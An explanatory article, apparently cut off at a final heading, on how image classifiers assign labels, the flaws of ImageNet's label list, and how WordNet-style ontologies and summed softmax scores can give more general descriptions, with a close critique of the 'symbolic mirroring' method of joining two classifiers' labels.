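# Describing what an image classifier has learned with an ontology, not only its predicted label

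## Image classifiers, their labels and ontologies

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "sofa". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) are set by training on labelled photographs. An ontology is a machine-readable statement of the concepts in some domain, their properties and the relations between them, usually written by hand. It might record that huskies are dogs and that dogs are animals. A program can use this ontology to turn the classifier's "husky" into "a dog" or "an animal", or to work out what "husky" has in common with a second classifier's "beagle". Some researchers also hope to use ontologies to learn something about the network itself.

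### From a photograph to a top label

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, typically three per pixel. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces one raw score for every label on the list. Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into output scores. For $K$ labels with raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the output score of label $k$ is

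$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Softmax takes the exponential of each input score, which makes every term positive, then divides by the total so that the output scores sum to 1. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) contains the short proof. The top label is the one with the largest output score.

Here is an invented classifier with only six labels, and the numbers it might produce for one photograph of a dog:

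| Label | Raw score | Exponential | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| husky | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.48 |
| beagle | 2.8 | 16.4 | 0.40 |
| tabby cat | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| sofa | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| dog sled | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| park bench | −1.0 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The top label, "husky", doesn't show how close "beagle" came. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that a model is uncertain between two classes when their probabilities are similar, but taking the maximum still picks one. Raising beagle's raw score from 2.8 to 3.1 would change the top label to "beagle", although no output score would change by more than 0.08.

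The ratio of two softmax output scores is $p_i / p_j = \exp(z_i - z_j)$, so only differences between raw scores affect the output scores, and adding 10 to all six raw scores would change nothing. An output score therefore compares a label only with the other labels on the list, not with "none of these". If the classifier is given a photograph of a teapot, which isn't on the list, the six output scores will still sum to 1 and one of the six labels will still come top.

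In ordinary training, an algorithm compares the output scores with the label a person gave the photograph, and adjusts the weights to raise that label's score. It treats the labels as numbered slots, with slot 1 no more similar to slot 2 than to slot 6. The procedure therefore includes no information that huskies and beagles are both dogs, and the network has to learn anything about dogs in general from the pictures.

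### What a list of labels leaves out

The best-known label list has 1,000 entries and comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs from the web. When researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean ImageNet-1k, the subset used in an annual contest between classifiers. It contains 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026). For the classification task, each image has exactly one reference label.

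An image often needs more than one label. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) show a photograph with the reference label "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. Much of this problem comes from how people built the dataset. Software proposed a label from the text around a web image, and crowd workers checked whether the named object was there. Nobody asked them what else was in the picture, or whether a neighbouring class would fit better.

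Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, later went through all 50,000 validation images again. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they report that 33.3% of the images need more than one label, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and 3.8% of the images show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Earlier re-annotation projects put the share of multi-label images between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to initially labelling everything they could find, so the share depends on how thoroughly annotators look. Even the lowest estimate is about one image in nine. The 3.8% are teapot cases, in which the classifier has to output a label even though every label on the list is wrong.

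General terms are missing too, by design. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) says the 1,000 classes were chosen so that none is an ancestor of another in ImageNet's hierarchy of concepts. Kisel and colleagues dispute how well this rule holds in practice. More than a tenth of the classes are dog breeds, but "dog" is not a class. A classifier that separates dogs from everything else perfectly but cannot tell breeds apart therefore cannot output "dog" as a label.

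This would matter less if users could check each answer, as developers can during development. The standard method, described in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), is to withhold a random set of labelled examples from training and measure the error on them. By this method, EVA-02, the strongest of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, reaches 91.4% accuracy on the corrected ImageNet labels, counting any valid label as right. Developers can inspect the other 8.6%. They can't do this after deployment because nobody has labelled the new photographs. *Reflecting After Learning for Understanding* (Martie, Alam and colleagues, 2019) starts from this problem. Users have only an average accuracy, which holds only if the new photographs resemble the test photographs and doesn't show which answers are wrong. The output scores can't replace a reference label either, since they come from the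 same weights that produced the answer.

### WordNet, where ImageNet's labels come from

ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words developed at Princeton. WordNet also contains the missing general terms, a few levels above the categories on the list. Miller (1995) explains in *WordNet* that the database's basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one meaning. The noun "leaf" belongs to three synsets, which stand for the part of a plant, the sheet of paper, and the hinged flap of a table.

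Pointers connect the synsets, and the most useful one here is "kind of". A sugar maple is a kind of maple, a maple is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant. The relation is transitive, so a sugar maple is also a kind of plant. Since a synset usually has only one immediate parent, the "kind of" pointers arrange the nouns into a hierarchy. Other pointers record parts, such as the brim of a hat.

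Each ImageNet category corresponds to one noun synset in WordNet. *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018) gives the example of banana, which has the identifier n07753592. WordNet defines the ImageNet class "tabby cat" as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black". ImageNet has pictures for 21,841 synsets, and the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet contest were selected from these.

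A more general term for a label can sometimes be looked up. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* does this for all of ImageNet-1k with a script that finds the synset for each class, collects every ancestor, and compares the ancestors with a fixed set of 55 broad concepts such as plant, tool and vehicle. Because the script uses only the class and not the pixels, every image in a class gets the same concepts. A description produced this way can therefore seem to fit a photograph without being based on it.

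WordNet is often used as an ontology, although it was designed as a dictionary. Kaplan and Schubert (2001), in *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet*, observe that its makers did not intend it as the kind of type hierarchy that AI systems use. It is still adequate for finding a concept's ancestors, apart from some errors.

### A six-label ontology

Lécué and Wu (2018), in *Semantic Explanations of Predictions*, describe an ontology as a hierarchy of concepts with "is a" links, to which its creator can add any number of other relations. It is easy to draw as a graph, with concepts as points and relations as arrows. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023) notes that a concept is also called a class, and a relation is also called a property or a role. Keeping "property" for a feature of one thing and "relation" for a link between two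 helps avoid confusion.

Take the six labels again. Each becomes an individual, meaning a single named item. A class is a set of individuals, and this ontology has four: dog, animal, furniture and vehicle. It has one property, "seats people", and one relation, "pulls". Its author has written down these facts:

| Individual | Class | Seats people | Pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | dog | | |
| husky | dog | | dog sled |
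| tabby cat | animal | | |
| sofa | furniture | yes | |
| park bench | furniture | yes | |
| dog sled | vehicle | yes | |

An empty cell means only that nobody entered a fact there. (There are of course many huskies in the world, and treating "husky" as one individual is a shortcut. Martie and colleagues take the same one, because it lets a program match each label to a single entry.)

The table covers particular individuals. An ontology also contains general axioms, which hold for whole classes. In the notation of description logic, the family of formal languages behind most modern ontologies, three of them could be:

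- $\mathsf{Dog} \sqsubseteq \mathsf{Animal}$: every dog is an animal.
- $\mathsf{Furniture} \sqsubseteq \neg\mathsf{Vehicle}$: no piece of furniture is a vehicle.
- $\top \sqsubseteq \forall \mathsf{pulls}.\mathsf{Vehicle}$: whatever anything pulls is a vehicle.

The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "is a subset of", and $\top$ is the class of all things. Specialists call the general axioms the TBox and the facts about individuals the ABox. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) warn in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* that some writers use "ontology" for the TBox alone and others use it for both. The wider sense suits classifiers better because the labels enter the ontology as individuals. The usual file format is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which is a World Wide Web Consortium standard.

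A reasoner is a program that derives what follows logically from all this. Nobody wrote that a husky is an animal. To find out whether it follows, a typical reasoner assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

1. Suppose the husky is not an animal.
2. The table lists the husky as a dog.
3. Every dog is an animal, so the husky is an animal.
4. Steps 1 and 3 cannot both hold, so the supposition is false, and "the husky is an animal" follows.

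*To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) explains that most interesting queries reduce to consistency checks of this sort, and names Pellet, HermiT and Konclude as popular reasoners. The checks become harder and take more computing time as the language gets richer, which is why there are many description logics.

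The same reasoning can also catch errors in the facts. Suppose a program adds "husky pulls sofa". The third axiom then makes the sofa a vehicle, but the table lists it as furniture, and the second axiom rules out being both. Lazzari and colleagues give a similar example with musicians. In their ontology only artists can influence artists, so a claim that the record label Dischord Records influenced The Smiths would make the label an artist, which another axiom forbids. In both cases the reasoner detects a contradiction between statements. It has no access to sofas or photographs, so if the table had listed the sofa as a vehicle by mistake, the reasoner would have derived the consequences of that too.

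When two labels differ, the most useful thing to derive is often their lowest common ancestor, the most specific class that contains both. Finding it means listing every class each individual belongs to, keeping the classes that appear on both lists, and taking the one that contains no other shared class. Beagle and husky both belong to dog, animal and $\top$, the class of all things, so their lowest common ancestor is dog. For husky and tabby cat it is animal. Husky and sofa share only $\top$, which is useless because it is true of any photograph.

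Those results differ in specificity, or how much they rule out. "Dog" leaves two of the six labels, "animal" leaves three, and "thing" leaves all six. A unified description of two differing labels can use a shared ancestor, a shared property or a relation. Sofa and dog sled share no class below $\top$, but both seat people. Husky and dog sled share no useful class or property, but huskies pull dog sleds.

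### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose a photograph shows a husky, one classifier outputs "beagle", another outputs "tabby cat", and a reasoner joins the two labels into "animal". We can ask whether "animal" is true of the image, whether it adds anything to the top label, and whether it matches what the networks learned. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

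"Animal" is true of the image, even though both labels are wrong. A person can confirm that by looking at the photograph, without knowing anything about either network.

It is unclear whether combining two classifiers' labels through an ontology adds information when the result is a more general label. If the first classifier's top label is "beagle", the ontology already implies "animal" without the second classifier. The second classifier's output does give a reason to replace "beagle" with a more general label that is more likely to be correct. Relations in the ontology can add information that neither label contains, but that information may be false. For example, the ontology yields "husky pulls dog sled" from "husky" and "dog sled", which is false if the dog in the picture is asleep beside the sled.

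Martie and colleagues found that people mostly accepted descriptions that an ontology produced from classifiers' labels, including some built from wrong labels, and concluded that the method "could help reveal what is learned in a classifier". But if a six-sided die with a label on each face landed on "beagle" and then "tabby cat", the ontology would also return "animal", although a die has learned nothing. Dice would produce true descriptions less often than trained networks do, which suggests that the networks' mistakes tend to be close to the correct label. It does not show that either network contains anything corresponding to "animal". A description is plausible if people accept it as fitting the image, and faithful if it matches what the network actually represents and uses. A survey of viewers can establish that a description is plausible, but showing that it is faithful requires evidence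 from the network itself.

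## Joining two classifiers' labels through an ontology

The classifiers AlexNet (2012) and ResNet (2016) both mislabel one ImageNet photograph of a mammal, AlexNet as "arctic fox" and ResNet as "ox". Martie and colleagues begin with this photograph because both labels are still loosely right, since foxes and oxen are mammals. For their second photograph, AlexNet outputs "desk" and ResNet outputs "desktop computer". ImageNet's reference label is "desk", but the picture contains both objects, so neither answer is clearly a mistake.

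Symbolic mirroring looks up each classifier's top label in a hand-written ontology and returns what the ontology records about the two labels together. The name comes from the hope that the ontology will "mirror" some of the knowledge inside the classifiers.

Martie and colleagues use "view" to mean the knowledge encoded in a classifier, which the predicted label describes only loosely. On this account, "ox" is a rough name for whatever ResNet has computed from the photograph, because ResNet can output only 1,000 labels. They conjecture that convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of network for images, contain hidden knowledge that describes an image even when the prediction is wrong. If so, two wrong labels could still reflect something that both networks got right.

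Because a program can look up labels but not views, Martie and colleagues assume that views relate to each other as their labels do, since labels loosely describe views. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose AlexNet had output "arctic fox" because of a pale background, and ResNet had output "ox" because of something shaped like a horn. The ontology would still place both labels under "mammal", although the two networks had responded to quite different things. Martie and colleagues don't test the assumption, so it remains unclear whether the result reveals learned knowledge.

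### The converge algorithm

The program sends a photograph to both classifiers, keeps each one's top label, loads the ontology, and runs two operations, "explain" and "converge". Explain returns how the labels differ by class, for example that a desk is a kind of furniture and a desktop computer is a kind of computing device. If a label has no entry in the ontology, explain returns nothing, and converge also lacks the input it needs.

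Converge takes the two labels, the ontology and a reasoner (Pellet, in this case), and goes through five steps:

1. Match each label to an individual. The program searches the ontology for an individual with the same name as the label.
2. Intersect the properties. It collects every property of the first individual and every property of the second, and keeps those on both lists.
3. Query the relations. It asks for any relation between the two individuals. If the ontology contains "chimpanzee eats banana", then the labels "chimpanzee" and "banana" return that statement.
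4. Find the lowest common ancestor. It lists each individual's ancestors from the closest to the furthest, by asking for the parents, then the parents' parents and so on, and takes the closest ancestor that appears on both lists.
5. Return the union of whatever steps 2, 3 and 4 produced.

For individuals $a$ and $b$, with $P(a)$ for the properties of $a$ and $R(a,b)$ for the relations between the two, the result is

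$$\text{Converge}(a,b) = \big(P(a) \cap P(b)\big) \cup R(a,b) \cup \{\text{LCA}(a,b)\}$$

The program uses the reasoner in steps 2 to 4, so facts inferred from the ontology count as much as facts stated in it. If the result isn't empty, the program has unified the pair. The class of all things evidently doesn't count as an ancestor. If it did, step 4 would succeed for every pair whose labels are in the ontology, but the program failed on many such pairs.

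Step 4 also assumes that there is a single lowest common ancestor. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) instead defines it as the set of common ancestors that have no other common ancestor below them. This set can have several members when a concept has more than one parent. If an ontology lists both "beagle" and "tabby cat" under "mammal" and under "pet", and neither class contains the other, then "mammal" and "pet" are both lowest common ancestors. A program that scans two ordered lists would return only the one that happened to come first.

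### Cases that succeed and a case that fails

These are some of the results that Martie and colleagues print:

| ResNet | AlexNet | Unified description | Found through |
|---|---|---|---|
| ox | arctic fox | mammal | ancestor |
| CD player | radio | listening device | ancestor |
| backpack | purse | carrying device | ancestor |
| table lamp | dining table | furniture | ancestor |
| ice cream | mashed potato | is edible; food family | property; ancestor |
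| ox | plow | ox help farm with plow | relation |
| crib | quilt | quilt lays on furniture crib | relation |

Step 4 produces the result for the ox and the arctic fox. The ox's nearest class in the ontology is "bovine family". The arctic fox doesn't belong to it, so the program moves up the ox's list until it reaches a class that is also on the fox's list, which is "mammal".

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, counted the ImageNet labels below each WordNet concept. "Mammal" covers 218 of the 1,000 labels, so it rules out the other 782. That is quite a lot for an answer derived from two wrong labels, and it can be enough for some uses, such as Martie and colleagues' example of a planning program that needs to know only that a primate is present. How specific the lowest common ancestor is depends on which classes the ontology's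 author included. WordNet, for example, also has the concept "placental mammal", which covers 212 labels and contains both oxen and foxes, so the same algorithm using WordNet would have returned that concept or something narrower.

The ox and the plow share no useful class, since the ox belongs to "bovine family" and the plow to "farming device". Step 3 finds the relation "help farm with", which the author had entered, and the program returns "ox help farm with plow". This description is richer than "mammal" because it connects two things that may both be in the picture. Like "husky pulls dog sled" in the previous section, it is also riskier, because the ox may be grazing next to an abandoned plow.

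For failures Martie and colleagues give only counts, but the six-label ontology from the previous section can supply one. Suppose one classifier outputs "tabby cat" and the other "sofa":

1. Both labels match an individual.
2. The sofa has the property "seats people". The cat has no recorded property, so the intersection is empty.
3. The only relation in the ontology is "pulls", which doesn't connect the two.
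4. The cat's ancestors are "animal" and the class of all things. The sofa's are "furniture" and the class of all things. Nothing useful is on both lists.
5. The union is empty, and the program reports no unified description.

If the ontology's author adds one line, "tabby cat lies on sofa", the same labels for the same photograph give a unified description. The classifiers haven't changed, so the earlier failure came from a gap in the ontology.

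A pair can fail in a second way, at step 1. If one of the labels is "teapot", which the six-label ontology doesn't contain, the algorithm stops before it compares anything. An author can fix this by adding the missing label and its class. To fix the first kind of failure, someone has to notice a connection between two things already in the ontology.

### An ontology written in three days

One of the paper's authors wrote the ontology in about three days using Protégé, a standard editor for OWL files. It has 139 classes, 25 relations and nine properties, which is small for a list of 1,000 labels. Martie and colleagues kept it small because they wanted a realistic limit on how complete the knowledge could be before the program ran.

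The ontology's author based the classes and properties on the full list of labels. Relations are harder to guess from a list of names, so the author inferred them from 20 example images for each of four categories: animals, electronics, food and furniture. A second author then chose the test pictures from the same four categories. The ontology's author didn't see the test pictures but knew the categories and could concentrate on them.

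WordNet would have provided ancestors for every label without manual work, as it does for the script in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*. But it has no pointer for an ox helping to farm with a plow, or for a quilt lying on a crib. The hand-written ontology has less coverage but includes statements like these, so it is fair to ask how much they contributed.

### The laboratory study

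Martie and colleagues ran the program on 950 ImageNet images: 250 each of animals, electronics and food, and 200 of furniture. They used three off-the-shelf classifiers without training them further. ResNet had an accuracy of 77.11% on ImageNet, AlexNet 54.92%, and SqueezeNet, a much smaller network designed to match AlexNet, 56.11%. They made one version of the program for each pair of classifiers.

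| | ResNet and AlexNet | ResNet and SqueezeNet | AlexNet and SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with two different top labels | 369 (39%) | 384 (40%) | 349 (37%) |
| Of these, both labels in the ontology | 239 (65%) | 220 (57%) | 215 (62%) |
| Of those in the ontology, unified | 159 (67%) | 158 (72%) | 161 (75%) |
| Unified, as a share of all disagreements | 43% | 41% | 46% |
| Unified, as a share of all 950 images | 17% | 17% | 17% |

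The last row is not in the paper, but it follows from the counts. It matters because Martie and colleagues sometimes describe their result as unifying views "for 41% to 46% of the images", when those are percentages of the images on which the classifiers disagreed. A user who ran the program on a folder of similar photographs would get a unified description for about one in six of them.

AlexNet and SqueezeNet are almost equally accurate, yet they disagreed nearly as often as ResNet and AlexNet, whose accuracies differ by 22 points. Classifiers with the same error rate can make different errors, so a developer doesn't need to pair a strong network with a weak one to get disagreements.

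The program does nothing with the remaining 566 to 601 images, for which both classifiers gave the same label. Some of those shared labels are almost certainly wrong. AlexNet is right on about 55% of ImageNet images, but it agreed with SqueezeNet on 63% of the images in the study. If the 950 photographs are typical of ImageNet, the two networks gave the same wrong label for at least 8% of them. A more general description would be useful for these mislabeled images, but the method can't find them because it detects possible errors only when the classifiers disagree.

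The overall rate is the product of two others:

$$\frac{\text{unified}}{\text{disagreements}} = \frac{\text{both in ontology}}{\text{disagreements}} \times \frac{\text{unified}}{\text{both in ontology}}$$

For ResNet and AlexNet this is 0.65 × 0.67, or about 0.43. Every pair with a missing label failed, so the product can't exceed the first factor. Martie and colleagues conclude that developers could improve the system by adding labels to the ontology as they come up. That would raise the first factor but might lower the second. They report that many of the labels in the experiment fell outside the four categories. A pair such as "sofa" and "volcano" won't share much even after developers add both labels.

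Martie and colleagues class 78 to 79% of the unifications as common ancestors, which they call abstractions, 14 to 16% as shared properties and 5 to 8% as relations. These are shares of 184 to 192 unifications from about 160 pairs of labels, because one pair, such as ice cream and mashed potato, can have more than one unification. The share of pairs joined by a common ancestor is higher, at 149 of 159 for ResNet and AlexNet, 143 of 158 for ResNet and SqueezeNet, and 149 of 161 for AlexNet and SqueezeNet.

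That leaves 10, 15 and 12 pairs with no common ancestor, which match the paper's counts of relations. The most likely explanation is that relations joined exactly the pairs that had no common ancestor, and that shared properties never joined a pair on their own. This would make sense, because two edible things will usually both be foods, and the ontology already has a class for foods. If this explanation is right, removing every property from the ontology would have left the unification rate unchanged, and removing every relation would have lost 6 to 9% of the unified pairs.

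The classifiers are old by now. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models already exceed 95% accuracy on newer sets of ImageNet labels, which accept more than one answer for many images. If two classifiers each give a valid label for 95% of images, both are right on at least 90%. They can still disagree on those images, as with the desk and the desktop computer. So with current models, a larger share of disagreements would probably involve two true labels for two different objects. For such a pair, a common ancestor like "furniture or equipment" is less informative than either label, so a relation between the two is more interesting to look for.

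### The office camera and the check on relations

These networks were trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so Martie and colleagues also tried the ResNet and AlexNet version on live video. Someone carried a camera around an office while a speech synthesizer read out the unified descriptions. The program processed 55 images. The classifiers disagreed on 39 (71%), and the program unified their labels for 20 of those (51%). Both labels were in the ontology for 29 of the disagreements, and the program unified 69% of those.

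The unification rates in the office and the laboratory are close, which Martie and colleagues take as a sign that the approach carries over to new data. But the classifiers' disagreement rate rose from 39% on ImageNet's images to 71% on the office images. The office also suits this ontology, which its author built with furniture and electronics in mind. Both labels were in the ontology for 74% of the office disagreements, against 65% in the laboratory. The sample is effectively smaller than the number of images, since successive images from a moving camera often show the same desk. Martie and colleagues did not run a survey to check whether the spoken descriptions were true.

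The person who wrote the relations had inferred them from example images, so they needed a separate check because they might not hold in the test images. Seven people each answered 37 questions. Each question showed an image with the relation that the program had produced for it, and the choices were "relationship exists" and "relationship does not exist". The number of questions matches the total of 10, 15 and 12 relations from the three versions of the program. For 29 of the 37 (78%), most of the seven people said that the relation existed in the image.

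That is respectable for statements that the program derived without access to the pixels. The evidence is weakened, though, because four of the seven raters were co-authors of the paper, enough to form a majority, and the instructions didn't define "relationship". A rater might accept "quilt lays on furniture crib" because quilts generally do, or only because the quilt in the picture visibly does. Even if the ratings are correct, about one relation in five was false of its picture, and relations seem to be all that the ontology's extra content added to the unification rate.

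### What the unification rate measures

The unification rate is the share of disagreements for which the ontology records something that the two labels have in common. It depends on both the classifiers and the ontology, but its calculation doesn't use the photographs, so a pair of labels can count as unified even when the shared description is false. Martie and colleagues assessed the truth of the descriptions separately, in a survey of 24 people.

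The rate also takes no account of specificity. "Listening device" and "mammal" each count as one success, although the first rules out far more. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* offers one way to give credit for depth. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) gives every link in a hierarchy a weight, such that the weights on any path from the root to a label sum to 1. The score of two labels is the total weight of the links that their paths share:

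$$L(a,b) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{path}(a) \,\cap\, \text{path}(b)} w(e)$$

The score compares a predicted label with the true one, but it can also compare two predictions. In the six-label ontology, let the three links from "thing" to "animal", from "animal" to "dog" and from "dog" to "husky" each weigh 1/3. Husky and beagle share the first two links and score 2/3, husky and tabby cat share only the first and score 1/3, and husky and sofa share none and score 0. The unification rate would count husky and beagle the same as husky and tabby cat. A designer chooses the weights, so the score isn't objective either, but an author couldn't raise it much by adding one very broad class.

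A single broad class can greatly raise the unification rate. Yosinski and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how often two labels would unify by chance. In WordNet, 522 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels are artifacts, 410 are organisms, and none are both. For two different labels drawn at random, the probability that both are artifacts is 522/1000 × 521/999, or 27%, and the probability that both are organisms is 410/1000 × 409/999, or 17%. An ontology with only those two classes would thus unify 44% of random pairs. Adding WordNet's "physical entity", which covers 997 labels, would raise this to 99%.

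The similarity between this 44% and the study's 41 to 46% doesn't show that the method is no better than chance. Many of the study's pairs failed because a label was missing, and classes such as "carrying device" are much narrower than "artifact". But the calculation does mean that a unification rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rate the same ontology would give for random labels.

Martie and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether the split between unified pairs and failures differed from 50:50. For ResNet and AlexNet, the program unified 159 pairs and failed on 210, so it unified significantly fewer than half of the disagreements (p = 0.008). Half is not a meaningful baseline here, because random labels could produce a rate well above or below it.

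A more useful test would shuffle the labels, pairing ResNet's label for one photograph with AlexNet's label for another, running converge on the two, and repeating this a few thousand times. The difference between the real rate and the shuffled rate would show how much of the result depends on the two networks having processed the same picture. The paper doesn't make this comparison. There is good reason to expect a difference, because networks tend to confuse similar things. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) sorted the ImageNet classes in WordNet order and found that classifiers' confusions fell into the same groups as the hierarchy, although training had not used the hierarchy.

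The shuffle would need to stay within a category to be a strict test. All 950 images came from four categories, and the ontology's author knew which. If two networks could recognise only that a picture showed food, and then picked food labels at random, the ontology would still unify nearly every pair under "food family". So the 67 to 75% for pairs in the ontology probably reflects mostly how often both networks chose labels from the same broad category. This is useful to know about a pair of classifiers, but it is a much coarser kind of agreement than the example of "CD player" and "radio" unified under "listening device" suggests.

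### Choosing between the labels instead

Symbolic mirroring treats two different labels as partial descriptions of one picture. Another approach is to treat them as a contradiction and decide which to keep. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors, which draw and label a box around each object. For each detector and class, the program decides whether to accept that detector's labels for that class. Rules learned from each detector's training data flag suspicious labels. An object receives a label if an accepted detector proposed it and no rule flagged it, and a logical constraint forbids two conflicting labels on one object. The program searches for the set of acceptances that labels the most objects while keeping the rate of conflicts below a limit. On 15 sets of simulated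 aerial images, this improved accuracy by an average of 16.6% relative to the best single detector.

The constraint suits a box around one object, which can't be both a vehicle and a pedestrian, but it doesn't suit a whole photograph, where "desk" and "desktop computer" can both be correct. A program that selects among proposed labels can keep a correct, specific label such as "beagle", whereas symbolic mirroring would replace it with "dog" if the other classifier had output "husky". But for the photograph labeled "ox" and "arctic fox", the selecting program could only choose between two wrong answers, because neither classifier proposed "mammal".

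The methods also differ in how much people have to write by hand. The flagging rules in the 2025 system relied on hand-written cues, such as whether a box labeled "pedestrian" lies on a street. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaced these cues with a learned measure of how far a model's internal activity for an object lies from that of typical training examples of each class. Its F1 score came within 0.002 of the score with hand-written cues. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed labels that are right with the share of objects that get their correct label. The new system does better than the best form of majority voting when an attacker makes several detectors agree on a wrong label, but only equals it on ordinary data. The only hand-written knowledge left is that labels exclude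 one another. In symbolic mirroring, by contrast, the classifiers provide only two labels, and whoever wrote the ontology provides the rest of the description.

Symbolic mirroring also uses less of the classifiers' output than it could. The program stores each classifier's full list of output scores but passes only the top label to `converge`. Suppose ResNet's scores for a photograph are 0.48 for "husky" and 0.40 for "beagle", and AlexNet's top label is also "husky". The program finds no disagreement and returns no unified description, although ResNet's scores contain two strong candidates with "dog" as their lowest common ancestor.

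## What the output scores say beyond the top label

For a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier might give "garbage truck" a very small score and "carrot" a far smaller one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the ratios between wrong labels' scores show how a network tends to generalize. Since ordinary training treats all wrong labels alike, any order among their scores must come from the photographs and the network's structure. If that order follows the ontology even roughly, the scores can support a general description without a second classifier.

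### Information in the scores of wrong labels

*Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) credits Hinton and colleagues with the name "dark knowledge" for this hidden information. They put it to use through distillation, in which a small "student" network trains on the full output scores of a large "teacher" network. One obstacle is that many of the scores are tiny. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a score of $10^{-6}$ for "3" and $10^{-9}$ for "7", and give another 2 the reverse. That says which 2 looks like a 3, but numbers this small hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every raw score by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

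$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ brings the scores closer together. At $T = 20$, the first 2's score for "3" rises to about half its score for "2", and its score for "7" rises to about a third of its score for "2".

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. The small network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's scores at $T = 20$. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they raised its raw score for "3" by a constant. They chose the constant using the test set, which inflates the result a little. Whatever the small network had learned about 3s came from the scores for "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

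That experiment matters because there is a less interesting explanation for why distillation helps. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) cites recent studies in which dark knowledge acts mainly as regularization, meaning that soft targets keep a student from fitting its training labels too closely. Regularization could explain the drop from 146 errors to 74, but it can't easily explain how a student recognizes a digit it was never shown.

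The similarities aren't purely taxonomic, though. Hinton and colleagues also took a network trained on 100 million images with 15,000 labels, and grouped the labels that it tended to predict together. One group contained three kinds of bridge, a viaduct and a chimney. Another contained tea parties, baby showers and the Easter Bunny. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) averaged a network's scores over all images of each class and found similarities among animals, but also between birds and airplanes, which probably share a background of sky. That work writes the output for an image $x$ of class $k$ as

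$$f(x) = \mu_k + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the class average and $\delta(x)$ is what differs for this particular image. A description built from $\mu_k$ alone would be the same for every husky. The second term is what could make it a description of this photograph.

### A score for every concept

Take the six labels again, with new scores for a photograph of a husky: beagle 0.34, husky 0.30, tabby cat 0.21, sofa 0.10, park bench 0.03 and dog sled 0.02. The top label is "beagle", which is wrong. A program can score any concept $v$ in the ontology by adding the scores of the labels beneath it, written $L(v)$:

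$$p_v = \sum_{y \in L(v)} p_y$$

"Dog" scores 0.34 + 0.30 = 0.64, "animal" scores 0.85, and "furniture" scores 0.13. The classifier gets the breed wrong, but a program that reports "dog" describes the picture correctly.

Adding two labels' scores is valid if exactly one label is correct, because the chance that the animal is a beagle or a husky is then the sum of the two chances. The meaning of the sum is less clear for a photograph of a desk with a computer on it, because the scores must still total 1 even though two labels are correct.

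Here, the ontology only groups the labels. If every label scored 1/6, "dog" would get 0.33 and "animal" 0.50, which are their shares of the list. If the ontology were scrambled so that "dog" covered beagle and sofa, and "animal" covered those two and park bench, the husky photograph's scores would give them 0.44 and 0.47. High sums require the network to concentrate its scores on labels that the ontology groups together. Symbolic mirroring, which joins two top labels through an ontology, doesn't use this evidence about the network.

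A large group can still get a high sum just because it contains many labels. Yosinski and colleagues count 522 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels as artifacts, so a network that gave every label the same score would give "artifact" 0.52. *Coarse-to-Fine* (2026), which uses broad groups of ImageNet classes for image compression, found WordNet's groups too uneven in size to be useful. It replaced them with clusters computed from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. If WordNet's groups are kept, comparing a concept's score with its share of the labels helps account for group size.

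Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, suggests a method that doesn't need a hierarchy, which is to add labels to a set, from the highest score down, until their combined score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 this gives {beagle, husky, tabby cat}, which happens to be what "animal" covers. If "sofa" had come second, the most specific name for the set would have been "thing", whereas the ontology restricts the answer to groups that people have words for.

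### Why the root is always right

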